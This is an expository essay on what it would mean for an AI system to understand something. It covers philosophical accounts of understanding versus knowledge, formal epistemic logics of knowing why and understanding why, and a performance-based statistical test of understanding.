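# What it means for an artificial agent to understand something, and how to define it formally

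## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine understands

An artificial system has machine understanding if it is true to say that it understands something, such as a fact, English, or contract law. People disagree about whether any machine has it and about what it would consist of. Philosophers often begin from the common-sense idea that to understand a thing is to see how its parts fit together, which suggests that understanding comes in degrees. Beyond that they disagree, and their disagreement carries over into the debate about machines. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes many of the disputes more to different assumptions about what understanding requires than to different beliefs about what the machines do.

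Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, propose a way to get people who disagree about whether machines understand to address the same question. They treat understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T, so that every claim has the form "S understands T", and they ask whoever makes the claim to specify the system, the target and the relation. Changing only S or only T often changes the answer.

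People who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, care whether a machine understands because they have to rely on systems in situations that no test covered. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, give the example of a doctor deciding how far to trust an AI model's diagnosis. She needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments fit together or is parroting medical language.

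### How a language model works

Most of the current argument concerns language models, which are a kind of neural network. A neural network is a calculation that turns numbers representing an image or a text into numbers representing an answer. The numbers pass through layers of simple units called neurons, and each of the many connections between neurons has an adjustable strength, called its weight. The weights start out random, and a training algorithm changes them little by little to reduce the network's errors. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Harvard computer scientist Stratos Idreos describes a network that learns to find tumours from hundreds of scans with tumours and hundreds without, its weights shifting until the answers are right.

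A language model is a network that developers train to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) shows how one common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and gives each fragment a number. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers that encodes its possible meanings) and then revises the vector at each layer using the tokens around it. The vector for "bat" may start by encoding both the animal and the sporting meaning, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. During training, the algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the network's weights to make that token more probable. Developers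 repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. They reward outputs that human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that pass an automatic check. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

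A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations differ with every input. Activations are the values that the model's neurons take on while it processes a particular text. Researchers can record all of them exactly, whereas the smallest unit of a typical fMRI brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of nerve cells. Interpreting the activations is harder than recording them, because many artificial neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

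None of this settles whether a language model understands anything. We can describe each of its steps as arithmetic, but Queloz and Beckmann point out that the same description fits both an accurate diagnosis and a ludicrous one. A simple training goal also does not guarantee a simple mechanism. Keller and Eisenmann draw a comparison with evolution, which has simple basic objectives, survival and reproduction, but has led to animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

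### Which system

Chen and colleagues separate four levels at which someone might specify S, and each has a parallel among people.

| Level | What S is | A question about machines | A question about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | A technique or architecture, before any training | Do transformer-based language models understand language? | Do human beings understand language? |
| Trained system | One particular model with fixed weights | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? | Do graduates of a certain language school understand English? |
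| Embedded system | A trained model with access to tools, reference material or human help | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person prompts it step by step? | Do graduates with pencil and paper understand first-order logic? |
| Distributed system | The model and its tools or partners as a single unit | Do GPT-4 and the person prompting it, as a unit, understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

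A claim at the base level covers every model that anyone could build to that design. The claim that no language model can understand language is therefore much stronger than the claim that GPT-3.5 does not, and no list of GPT-3.5's mistakes could establish the stronger claim. With embedded systems, it is hard to say whether to credit the model or the rest of the system. A model that bungles long multiplication will get the right answers with a calculator, but it is doubtful that the model then understands multiplication any better.

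In ordinary speech, people mix up these levels, saying "ChatGPT" when they mean a model or naming a model when they mean the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Some products also internally route each query to one of several models, so an outsider may not know which S gave the answer.

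A case from November 2026 shows how much the choice can matter. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. The proof establishes that the hypothesis is true, but it leaves open who understands why. The candidates include Claude alone, Claude with the proof checker, and Claude together with Alpöge. One could also argue that nobody understood why at 17.4 million lines, and that shortening the proof was a step towards understanding as well as a convenience.

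### Which target

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) lists fields of study, states of affairs, institutions and other people among the things that people understand, and notes that it is not obvious what they have in common. A medical chatbot, for example, may know that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy. It may or may not grasp the reason, which is that without vitamin C the body cannot make sound collagen, so gums and blood vessels weaken. Philosophers call a grasp of the reason understanding-why. Other things for the chatbot to understand are nutrition as a whole, in which scurvy is one case among many, the English language, and the patient, who lives on tea and toast and is embarrassed to say so. Showing that it understands one of these does not show that it understands the others.

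Philosophers call understanding of a whole subject, or domain understanding, "objectual understanding". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* cites Jonathan Kvanvig's examples of understanding the presidency and understanding politics. With language models, it is especially easy to confuse understanding a language with understanding the things people use it to talk about. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) therefore separates whether the models acquire a systematic understanding of human language from whether that gives them any wider understanding of the world.

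A small change in T, the thing to be understood, can reverse the verdict on whether a system understands it. Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan, and the Harvard Gazette reports that 99% of the directions it gave were accurate. When the team tried to reconstruct the map those directions implied, they found invented roads, jumps across Central Park and diagonal routes across a right-angled grid. The model did very well if T is how to get from one corner to another, but if T is the layout of Manhattan, Vafa's judgment is that it had no real conception of the place. That judgment relies on a view about the relation between S and T, that understanding a city requires a coherent map of it, which someone who cares only about arriving might not share.

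### Evidence for understanding, and understanding itself

Chen and colleagues think that many arguments about AI go wrong because people cite a test score without saying whether it is part of what understanding is (in philosophers' terms, whether it *constitutes* understanding) or only evidence of it. A high temperature, for example, is evidence of an infection but not part of what an infection is, and a patient can have either without the other.

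Their example from ordinary life is the bar exam. Law students who score well get a licence to practise, mostly because a high score is a good sign of other things, such as knowing the law and being able to apply it to new cases. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored in the top 10%. This would show that it understood the law if legal understanding consisted of scoring well. But if the score is a sign of understanding, the inference depends on a link between scores and abilities that examiners have observed in people, and we can't assume that link holds for a language model.

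They sharpen the point with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a look-up table. It stores a finite list of observed falls and returns the distance that goes with each time on the list. EQUATION works the distance out from Newton's laws, using the formula

d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. For two seconds it gives 19.6 metres and for four seconds 78.4, since doubling the time quadruples the distance. The formula ignores air resistance, however, and real objects mostly fall through air. On the times that LOOK-UP has stored, EQUATION can therefore be the less accurate of the two. On one and the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%.

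Two scientists, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, accept all of this. Dr Benchmark thinks test performance is at least part of what understanding is, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence of understanding and looks at how each system works. EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance, which the table leaves implicit at best, so Dr Decode ranks EQUATION higher. The two scientists agree on how objects fall and what each system will output, but disagree about what understanding is, so dropping more objects from more towers would not settle their disagreement.

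A different test might persuade Dr Benchmark to prefer EQUATION, though. If both systems are asked about 2.5 seconds and the table has no entry for it, LOOK-UP has nothing to return, while the formula gives 30.6 metres. Anyone who judges systems by their performance on new cases can prefer EQUATION without looking inside it. The two scientists would then agree on the ranking but still disagree about the reasons for it. With a table big enough to cover every case, LOOK-UP would be roughly the machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined, and the scientists would disagree about the ranking again.

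The choice of target also matters. If T is objects falling in a vacuum, EQUATION captures almost everything there is to understand. But the formula omits the air, which is the main influence on how a leaf falls in a garden. For that target, a table of measured leaf falls at least contains the air's effects.

### Two core accounts and two further requirements

Dr Decode and Dr Benchmark stand for the two core accounts in Chen and colleagues' classification. On a *model-based* account, understanding depends on what a system has inside it, such as representations or procedures that mirror the target. On an *ability-based* account, it depends on what the system can do. Either account may also include an *etiology-based* requirement, that the internal model or the ability must have the right causal history, one that connects it to the target. It may also include a *phenomenology-based* requirement,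 that the system must have certain feelings or subjective experiences. Critics have used John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers Chinese messages by following a rule book, to argue that neither right answers nor right procedures guarantee understanding.

The additions can change a verdict. If LOOK-UP's entries come from real measurements, its history connects it to real falls through air, and it might then have some understanding of a narrow target, though hardly of gravity. Experience doesn't readily help us choose between a table and a formula, but it seems more relevant when T is a person or an emotion. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree over whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has decoded key features of anxiety from the system's internal layers, another has excellent benchmark results, a third has studied the system's training and its interactions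 with the world, and the fourth has a theory of whether it ever feels anxious. All four could be right about their own evidence, but a regulator deciding whether the system may prescribe drugs for anxiety would need to know which evidence counts.

Chen and colleagues endorse no single account and suggest that the choice depends partly on what the system is for. In their view, performance may matter most in a tool, internal structure in a chess program that people study to learn from, and history or experience in a companion or therapist.

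Queloz and Beckmann give reason to doubt the remark about tools. Their doctor is using a model as a tool, and she may know that it scores 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnosis. But a model that relies on shortcuts could have the same score as one that tracks the causes of disease, and she consulted the model because her case was unusual. She could ask how it did on similar cases, but which cases count as similar depends on what is causing the illness, and that is what she is trying to find out. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she needs to know about something in the model that persists from one case to the next. A defender of an ability-based account can accept much of this and reply that she still wants to know about an ability, only a wider one than the benchmark measured.

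## How understanding differs from knowledge, and a logic for the difference

A house burns down, and an adult tells a child that faulty wiring caused the fire. The child believes this and can tell her friends, so she knows why the house burned down. But she has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so she couldn't answer a friend who asked. This case comes from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. *Understanding and Explanation* (Wei, 2024) uses it to motivate a logic that distinguishes knowing why from understanding why.

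An electrician could tell the child more. A sound joint between two wires has almost no electrical resistance, but a loose one might have half an ohm. The joint gives off heat at a rate equal to the square of the current times the resistance, so at 15 amps a half-ohm joint gives off about 112 watts, slightly more than a bright incandescent bulb, inside a timber wall. Philosophers disagree about what a person who understands all this has that the child lacks.

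### What the child is missing

Alison Hills thinks that the child lacks a kind of control over the link between the wiring and the fire. Suppose that q is the reason why p. Someone who understands why p can, in the right circumstances, do six things:

1. follow an explanation of why p that someone else gives;
2. explain why p in her own words;
3. conclude from q that p is true, or probably true;
4. conclude from q′, a fact similar to q, that p′, a fact similar to p, is true or probably true;
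5. give q as the explanation when she learns that p;
6. give q′ as the explanation when she learns that p′.

The child can give the right explanation of this fire by repeating it. She might even predict a fire if she heard that another house had faulty wiring. But she would fail on slightly less similar cases, such as an extension lead that melts when someone plugs three heaters into it. Hills's account therefore depends heavily on what counts as "similar", and how much a person understands will depend on how different from the original case we allow the questions to be.

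James Woodward's proposal is narrower and easier to score. As Chen and colleagues describe it, "seeing" how things connect amounts to being able to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" If the loose joint had carried 5 amps rather than 15, it would have given off a ninth of the heat, about 12 watts, and the house would probably not have burned down. If the owners had painted the walls green, the house would have burned down anyway. The second answer counts too, because understanding the fire includes knowing which changes would have made no difference.

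Jonathan Kvanvig and Stephen Grimm say instead that the child fails to grasp certain connections, though they locate the connections differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kvanvig holds that they link pieces of information the person has and make that information coherent. Grimm (2014) argues in *Understanding as knowledge of causes* that we primarily understand the actual causal relationships in the world, or more broadly the relationships that determine what could and could not have happened. The encyclopedia also describes John Greco's distinction between the *vehicle* and the *object* of understanding, which makes the two views easier to combine. A map of Midtown Manhattan is normally a vehicle, and the streets are the object. Kvanvig's coherent information could be the vehicle by which someone grasps Grimm's causes.

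Neither view explains much without an account of grasping. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, treats grasping as a psychological act different from the one often involved in knowing. If "grasping" means only "whatever the child lacks", the account is circular. Hills and Woodward avoid this by naming things that a person who grasps a connection can do.

Mathematics is awkward for anyone who ties understanding to causes. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, discusses a theorem about numbers that are the sum of two squares, such as 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Multiply any two such numbers and the result is another one: 5 × 13 = 65 = 7² + 4². School algebra is enough to prove it:

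(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Multiplying out the brackets proves this, but Avigad finds that it leaves the result mysterious. A second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Each has a *norm*, a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Any sum of two squares is the norm of some number, so the product of two such sums is also a norm, and therefore a sum of two squares. Someone who has checked only the algebra knows that the theorem is true and can prove it, but still seems to lack something that the second proof supplies. Nothing caused the theorem to be true, and 5 × 13 could not have been anything but 65, so it is unclear what Woodward's questions would be about. Grimm's broader phrase about what could have happened could cover such cases, though it doesn't specify how.

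### Whether more knowledge would be enough

The traditional view is that the child only needs to know more. Grimm traces it through a long line of philosophers, who held that learning the causes of an eclipse takes us from knowing that it occurred to understanding why. Paulina Sliwa defends a modern version, in which understanding why something is the case is the same as knowing why. She can say either that the child still needs to learn how faulty wiring causes fires, or that the child does understand the fire, though only slightly.

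Kareem Khalifa has worked out the second of these replies in detail. On his definition, which Wei quotes, a person has minimal understanding of why p if she believes that q explains why p and that belief is approximately true. The child therefore has minimal understanding. The higher levels are everyday understanding, the understanding of a typical scientist, and ideal understanding. Khalifa compares Alice, a leading atmospheric physicist, with her first-year student Bob. Both understand why the sky is blue, but she knows far more of the causes, theory and experimental results than he does. On this view, Bob needs only more and better knowledge of explanations to understand it as well as Alice does.

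Suppose we test the view by telling the child the rest of the explanation, and she memorises the sentence about current, resistance and heat but can only recite it. Hills would say that she understands no better than before, because believing another sentence doesn't give her the abilities that understanding consists of. A defender of the traditional view can reply that a child who can't draw the simplest conclusion from a sentence doesn't know what it states, only that adults say it. I find this reply reasonable, but it makes many of the abilities on Hills's list part of knowing an explanation, so the two views are much closer than they looked.

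Another argument for separating understanding from knowledge concerns luck. Suppose you ask a fire officer what caused a fire and get the right answer. Unknown to you, everyone else at the scene in uniform is dressed up for a costume party and would have invented an answer. Many philosophers deny that you know the cause, since you could easily have asked an impostor. Pritchard thinks you may still understand why the fire happened. Grimm argues that luck can undermine understanding just as it undermines knowledge. The question matters for language models because they learn from a mix of reliable and unreliable pages, and may pick up a correct explanation that they could easily have missed.

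### Whether understanding has to be true

Knowledge has to be true, so if understanding is a kind of knowledge, it has to be true as well. But science textbooks seem to be full of false assumptions that help students understand. To calculate a block's acceleration down a slope, a student assumes there is no friction and multiplies g by the sine of the slope's angle. For a slope of 30 degrees, this gives 4.9 metres per second squared. On a real plank with a little friction (a coefficient of 0.1), the acceleration is about 4.05. No plank is frictionless, so the assumption is always false, yet it helps her understand why blocks speed up faster on steeper slopes.

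Catherine Elgin concludes that understanding does not need to be true throughout. She cites Copernicus, who was wrong that the planets move in circles but understood their motions better than astronomers who put the Earth at the centre.

Philosophers who insist on truth reply that idealisations help, but not because of their false part. Michael Strevens, for instance, reads "let friction be zero" as conveying the true claim that friction makes no difference to the pattern we want to explain. Others allow peripheral claims about a subject to be false so long as the central ones are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats understanding-why separately from domain understanding here, which seems right, because it is much easier to demand that one reason be true than that everything a person thinks about mechanics be true.

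In practice, Elgin and her critics agree about more than they dispute. If the plank is covered in sandpaper, the block may not move at all, while the formula still gives 4.9. Both sides can say that a student who trusts the formula there has misunderstood something. The student needs to recognise where the idealisation stops working. EQUATION cannot do this, so it would apply Newton's formula even to a feather.

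### What an artificial agent would need

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to review fire claims, and the agent has read a report that identifies faulty wiring as the cause of a fire. The accounts set quite different requirements for the agent to count as understanding why the fire happened.

| Account | What the agent would have to do or contain | In the case of the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Hills | The six abilities, including those for similar cases | Explain the melted extension lead |
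| Woodward | Correct answers about what would change the outcome and what would not | Say what would follow from a smaller current, or from green walls |
| Kvanvig | Information that it connects and uses together | Notice that the joint can't be to blame if the power was off all week |
| Grimm | Something inside it that tracks real dependence | An internal quantity for resistance that raises its estimate of the heat |
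| Sliwa | Knowledge of the cause | Believe that the wiring was to blame, beyond printing the words |
| Khalifa | For minimal understanding, a belief in an approximately correct explanation | Believe the line in the report |
| Truth requirement | True central claims, with idealisations kept to where they work | Stop treating the joint's resistance as constant once it starts to melt |

An agent that only stores the report and returns it is at best in the child's position. Present-day language models are well beyond that. They can explain in several ways how wiring starts fires, and can also discuss extension leads, so on Hills's and Woodward's accounts the argument is about how broad and reliable these abilities are. On Grimm's account, good answers aren't enough to show that a system understands, because it might produce them without tracking the dependence.

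Applying Sliwa's and Khalifa's accounts to AI systems raises another problem, because knowledge normally requires belief and people disagree about whether AI systems believe anything. Chen and colleagues suggest extending such accounts to cover internal representations that are not beliefs but have similar causal or explanatory content.

### Knowing why: one explanation for every possibility

Logicians have tried to define the difference between knowing and understanding precisely. They start from epistemic logic, which describes what an agent knows using *possible worlds*, complete ways things might be. Agent i knows that φ, written Kᵢφ, if φ is true in every world that i can't rule out.

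Xu, Wang and Studer (2016), in *A Logic of Knowing Why*, add an operator for knowing why. Their idea depends on the order of two phrases:

- i knows that there is some explanation of φ;
- there is some explanation that i knows to be an explanation of φ.

A neighbour who thinks that either the wiring or a candle started the fire satisfies only the first, because the fire has an explanation in every world she can't rule out, but not the same one in each. To know why the fire started, she needs a single explanation that works in all of them.

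A model in this logic has five parts. There is a set W of worlds and a set E of explanations. For each agent i there is a relation Rᵢ, where wRᵢv means that at world w the agent can't rule out v. A function, here called Exp, takes an explanation t and a statement φ and returns the worlds at which t explains φ. Finally, a valuation V fixes which basic statements are true at which worlds. The statement "i knows why φ" is true at w if and only if

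there is a t in E such that, for every v with wRᵢv, φ is true at v and v is in Exp(t, φ).

It follows that whoever knows why φ also knows that φ. Someone who knows both why φ leads to ψ and why φ also knows why ψ. But knowing why φ and knowing why ψ does not guarantee knowing why both are true together. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with quantum mechanics and general relativity, which explain the very small and the very large but don't combine into a theory of everything. The logic can also describe what one agent knows about another's explanations, as when someone doesn't know why Fermat's last theorem is true but knows that Andrew Wiles does.

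### Understanding why: a second explanation

The child knows why in this sense, because "faulty wiring" explains the fire in every world that she can't rule out. Wei captures what she lacks by asking for a second explanation, of why the first one explains. Agent i understands why φ at w if and only if

there are t₁ and t₂ in E such that, for every v with wRᵢv, φ is true at v and, at v, t₂ explains why t₁ explains φ.

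In the fire example, t₁ is the faulty wiring and t₂ is the account of resistance and heat. In the theorem about squares, t₁ is the algebra and t₂ is the norms.

Wei then extends the chain. One explanation gives minimal understanding, two give everyday understanding, and three or more give what Wei calls demanding understanding. Ideal understanding needs a chain that ends in something self-evident, so that no further explanation is possible. The scale is close to Khalifa's. Minimal understanding is just knowing why, so the logic leaves open whether the child understands a little or not at all.

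The definition also doesn't exclude the child who has memorised the electrician's sentence, because she now has a t₂ and doesn't have to be able to use it. A longer chain isn't necessarily better. Wei accepts that the 2024 logic compares explanations only by depth, and so can't rank two equally long chains by how close they are to the correct science.

### Degrees, and understanding better than someone else

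Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives each explanation a numerical grade in place of a chain. The language has this syntax:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | (φ ∧ φ) | Kᵢφ | Uᵢⁿφ | (i ≻ j)φ

Here p is any basic statement, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Uᵢⁿφ means that agent i understands why φ to level n, where n is a positive whole number or ω, which stands for ideal understanding. (i ≻ j)φ means that i understands why φ better than j does.

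Models have the same parts as before, with two changes. A function gr assigns each explanation a grade of 0 or more, and each agent now has its own function Expᵢ, so an explanation can be available to one agent and not to another. There are also operations that build new explanations out of old ones:

- t · s applies one explanation to another, and its grade is at least the lower of their two grades.
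- t + s explains whatever either t or s explains, without settling which of them is right. Its grade must be lower than both, unless one of them already has grade 0, in which case it is 0.
- !t represents an agent's reflection on t as its reason for knowing something. Its grade is 2 if t has a positive grade, and 0 otherwise.
- c is an explanation of grade 1 that covers a chosen stock of self-evident logical truths.

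The truth conditions for "not", "and" and Kᵢ are the usual ones. The new conditions are:

- Uᵢⁿφ is true at w if and only if Kᵢφ is true at w and there is a single t, with gr(t) ≥ n, such that v is in Expᵢ(t, φ) for every v with wRᵢv.
- Uᵢ^ωφ is true at w if and only if Uᵢⁿφ is true at w for every whole number n.
- (i ≻ j)φ is true at w if and only if degᵢ(w, φ) > degⱼ(w, φ) and Kⱼφ is true at w.

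The degree degᵢ(w, φ) is the highest level to which i understands why φ at w. It is 0 if there is no such level, and ω if i reaches every level. The condition Kⱼφ lets us compare the child with an inspector, but not with somebody who has never heard about the fire.

A small model shows how this works. Let i be the inspector, j the child, and p the statement that the house burned down. p is true at both of the model's worlds, w and v. At w a loose joint caused the fire, and at v the cause was a cable that mice had chewed through. The inspector has examined the remains and can tell w from v, but the child can't. There are two basic explanations, equally available to both agents.

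| Explanation | Grade | Explains p at w | Explains p at v |
|---|---|---|---|
| t: the wiring was faulty | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| s: a loose joint overheated and set fire to the timber | 2 | Yes | No |

Suppose every sum has grade 0, and otherwise only what the rules require is added. At w the inspector has to consider only w, where s explains the fire, so her degree is 2. The child also has to consider v, where s fails, so she is left with t and her degree is 1. She knows that the house burned down, so (i ≻ j)p is true at w.

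At v the inspector has only t, so both agents have degree 1 and (i ≻ j)p is false. The child can't rule out v, so at w she doesn't know that the inspector understands the fire better than she does.

### What Wei proves about the system

The results depend on whether there is a highest level. If every level is at most some fixed number κ, Wei gives axioms and rules that are sound and complete, meaning they prove only what is true in all models and prove everything that follows from any given premises. One axiom is that if i understands φ better than j, and j understands it to level n, then i understands it to level n + 1. The axioms imply that no agent understands anything better than itself, and that if i understands φ better than j, and j better than k, then i understands it better than k.

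The bounded logic is also decidable, provided that the stock of self-evident truths is simple enough. A computer can in principle work out, for any formula, whether some model makes it true. The comparison is then only an abbreviation. With two levels, (i ≻ j)φ amounts to

Kⱼφ ∧ ((Uᵢ¹φ ∧ ¬Uⱼ¹φ) ∨ (Uᵢ²φ ∧ ¬Uⱼ²φ))

where ∨ means "or".

If there is no highest level, the comparison can no longer be defined as an abbreviation for a formula without ≻. Any such formula contains only finitely many levels, so choose an n above all of them. The formula then has the same truth value in a model where both agents have degree n as in one where i has degree n + 1 and j has degree n, but (i ≻ j)p is false in the first and true in the second.

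The full language also fails to be *compact*. In a compact logic, a set of statements can all be true together if every finite part of it can. The set containing (i ≻ j)p and Uⱼ¹p, Uⱼ²p, Uⱼ³p and so on is a counterexample. Any finite part of it can be true, because if m is the highest level mentioned, j can have degree m and i degree m + 1. But the whole set can't be true, because j would need degree ω and i can't have a higher degree than that. A finite proof can use only finitely many of these statements, so it can't derive the contradiction. Wei therefore adds a rule with infinitely many premises for inferring ideal understanding from understanding at every finite level, and proves that the enlarged system is complete. The bounded version would probably be better for running the logic on a computer, and would lose little except ideal understanding.

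### What the logic leaves undefined

None of these logics contains a theory of explanation. Xu and colleagues list causal, psychological, Darwinian and functional explanations, along with explanations from laws of nature, and deliberately stay neutral between them. In a model, E can be any set with the required operations. They borrow much of their formalism from a logic of justifications, though they recognize that justifying a belief differs from explaining a fact. For example, the length of a flagpole's shadow can justify a belief about the pole's height but doesn't explain that height. The rules of the logic would still allow E to consist of evidence of this kind.

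Wei also leaves the meaning of the grades to whoever applies the logic, suggesting that a higher grade might stand for specificity, integration with other knowledge, or robustness under changed circumstances. The second explanation, which distinguished the electrician from the child, is now represented only by a number. A modeller could assign grade 50 to the words "faulty wiring", and in the logic the child would then understand the fire to level 50.

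The treatment of sums can also give strange results. Suppose an investigator has one detailed account of how lightning started a forest fire and another of how an arsonist started it, each of grade 5, and can't tell which is right. The rules allow the sum of the two accounts to have grade 4. She would then have a level 4 understanding of why the forest burned without knowing what started the fire.

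Elgin and her critics disagree about whether an explanation has to be true. Their dispute has no counterpart in the formalism, because explanations in these models have no content that could be false. Xu and colleagues consider a different question, whether a statement has to be true if something explains it, and prove that this requirement does not change which formulas are valid.

I think a more serious problem is that agents in Wei's 2026 system always know how well they understand. If agent i understands why φ to level n, then i knows that it does, and if it doesn't, i knows that too. Grimm argues that understanding is not transparent in this way, and anyone who has felt sure of an explanation until asked to write it down will probably agree. The assumption fits a language model especially poorly if the model gives bad explanations as fluently as good ones.

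Finally, the logic provides no criterion for when a physical system has an explanation. In the 2016 logic, an agent that could rule out every world but the actual one would know why everything with an explanation is the case, even if it could use none of those explanations. The 2026 system gives each agent a separate function, which lets a modeller withhold explanations from an agent but provides no grounds for doing so. To apply the logic to the insurer's agent, someone would have to decide which possibilities the agent leaves open, which of its states or outputs count as explanations, and what grades to give them.

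Woodward's questions could supply part of this. We might credit the agent with the account of the loose joint if it correctly answers questions about changes in the current and the resistance, and raise its grade as it handles a wider range of changes. But then the definition of understanding would depend mostly on which questions we chose. Dr Decode would object to grading the agent by its answers at all.

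## Defining understanding by performance

Suppose the insurer's agent explains the fire, says correctly what a smaller current would have done, deals correctly with the melted extension lead, and keeps answering well however many questions it is asked. On a performance account, answering questions about fires this well is enough for the agent to understand them. On this view, anyone who disagrees ought to name a difference that somebody could notice, at least in principle.

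In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a judge, typing questions to a machine and a person, could tell which was which. Charles Sanders Peirce had stated a principle in 1878 that supports this kind of replacement. He held that we clarify a concept by considering what practical effects we take its object to have, and that our idea of those effects is our whole idea of the object. By this principle, if "understands contract law" and "answers questions about contract law well" have the same practical consequences, they express the same concept.

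*Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) gives a mathematical definition of understanding in terms of performance. Leyton-Brown and Shoham object that sceptics who say language models lack semantics or a world model rarely explain what would count as having either, such as whether it would be enough to link every word to an entry in a database of facts. If nobody can say, the demand for semantics can't settle whether a model understands.

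### The definition

A domain, in their sense, has four parts:

- Q, a set of questions;
- Δ, a probability distribution over Q, which fixes how likely each question is to come up;
- A, a set of possible answers, one of which is "I don't know";
- S, a scoring function, which gives every answer to every question a score from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0 is *ridiculous*.

Two more numbers make up the criterion: a passing grade, PG, and a much smaller ceiling on ridiculous answers, RID. Write ans(q) for the system's answer to a question q drawn from Δ. The system understands the domain if and only if

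E[S(q, ans(q))] ≥ PG and P(S(q, ans(q)) = 0) ≤ RID.

That is, its average score reaches the passing grade, and its chance of giving a ridiculous answer stays at or below the ceiling. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest a passing grade of about 0.7 and a ceiling below 0.001.

The ceiling limits failures that a high average can hide. A tax adviser might give excellent advice except that, one time in fifty, she tells a client that income earned in February is tax-free. Her average would be high, but most of us would doubt that she understands tax. The ceiling is above zero because people who understand a subject still have occasional lapses, and because no finite test could show that a system never has one. The score for "I don't know" depends on the question. It may be ridiculous as an answer to 1 + 1, but in 2024 it was close to perfect as an answer to whether P = NP, an open problem in computer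 science.

Whether an agent passes a test of understanding depends on which questions the tester chooses. We expect less of a schoolchild who understands arithmetic than of a professor who does. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also require that if a question is in the domain, its natural rephrasings are in it too. Many benchmarks don't meet that condition. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 language models in which reordering the options in a multiple-choice benchmark could change how well the models did.

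### How many questions it takes

Nobody can ask every question in an interesting domain, so the examiner draws some at random and works out what the results imply about the rest. The calculation uses a measure of how far an observed proportion x is from a possible true value y:

d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

After n questions, the examiner takes the smallest and largest y for which d(x, y) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n as the lower and upper limits on the true value, where δ is the risk of error the examiner accepts, say 0.05. The agent passes if the lower limit on its average score is at least PG and the upper limit on its rate of ridiculous answers is at most RID. It fails if the upper limit on its average score is below PG or the lower limit on its rate of ridiculous answers is above RID. The limits used to fail an agent are computed with δ/2 instead of δ, because there are two ways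 to fail it wrongly. If the agent neither passes nor fails, the examiner has to ask more questions.

| Questions asked | Limits on the true average, for an observed average of 0.9 | Upper limit on ridiculous answers, if there were none | The same, if there were three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.811 to 0.962 | 0.0295 | 0.0913 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 to 0.924 | 0.0030 | 0.0094 |
| 10,000 | 0.892 to 0.908 | 0.0003 | 0.0009 |
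| 100,000 | 0.898 to 0.903 | 0.00003 | 0.00009 |

A thousand questions pin down the average to within about two and a half points, which is usually enough. (An agent that averaged 0.72 would still be too close to a passing grade of 0.7 to call.)

Ridiculous answers are harder to rule out because they are rare. Leyton-Brown and Shoham set the ceiling on their rate, RID, so that an agent has a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without one. Solving (1 − RID)¹⁰⁰ = 0.95 gives roughly 0.0005, and they use 0.00052, or about one answer in 1,900. An agent exactly at that ceiling has a 59% chance of getting through 1,000 questions without a ridiculous answer, so passing a test of that length proves little. The chance falls to 5% only at about 5,800 questions, and they recommend 10,000 as a rule of thumb. If a person has to check each answer at $10 an answer, a test of that size costs $100,000,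 and the examiner must repeat it whenever the developer retrains the model.

Explanations can reduce the number of questions the examiner must ask. Suppose half the questions are multiplications and half are about literature, and the agent hands over the program it uses to multiply. If the program is correct, the examiner can skip the multiplications. Because literature is only half of the domain, the acceptable rate of ridiculous answers there is 0.00104, twice the rate for the whole domain, and about 2,900 answers with no ridiculous ones are enough. The reduction is greater for testing the average score, where each literature question replaces about four questions from the full mix.

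The explanation has to be a definite procedure, such as a program, an equation or a table that the agent consults. Fluent reasons aren't enough. In 2023 Leyton-Brown and Shoham told ChatGPT that event B happened during event A, and that event C started after A did and ended before B did. They asked whether B or C started first. The information doesn't determine the answer, but ChatGPT gave two different orders, one after the other, and confidently explained each.

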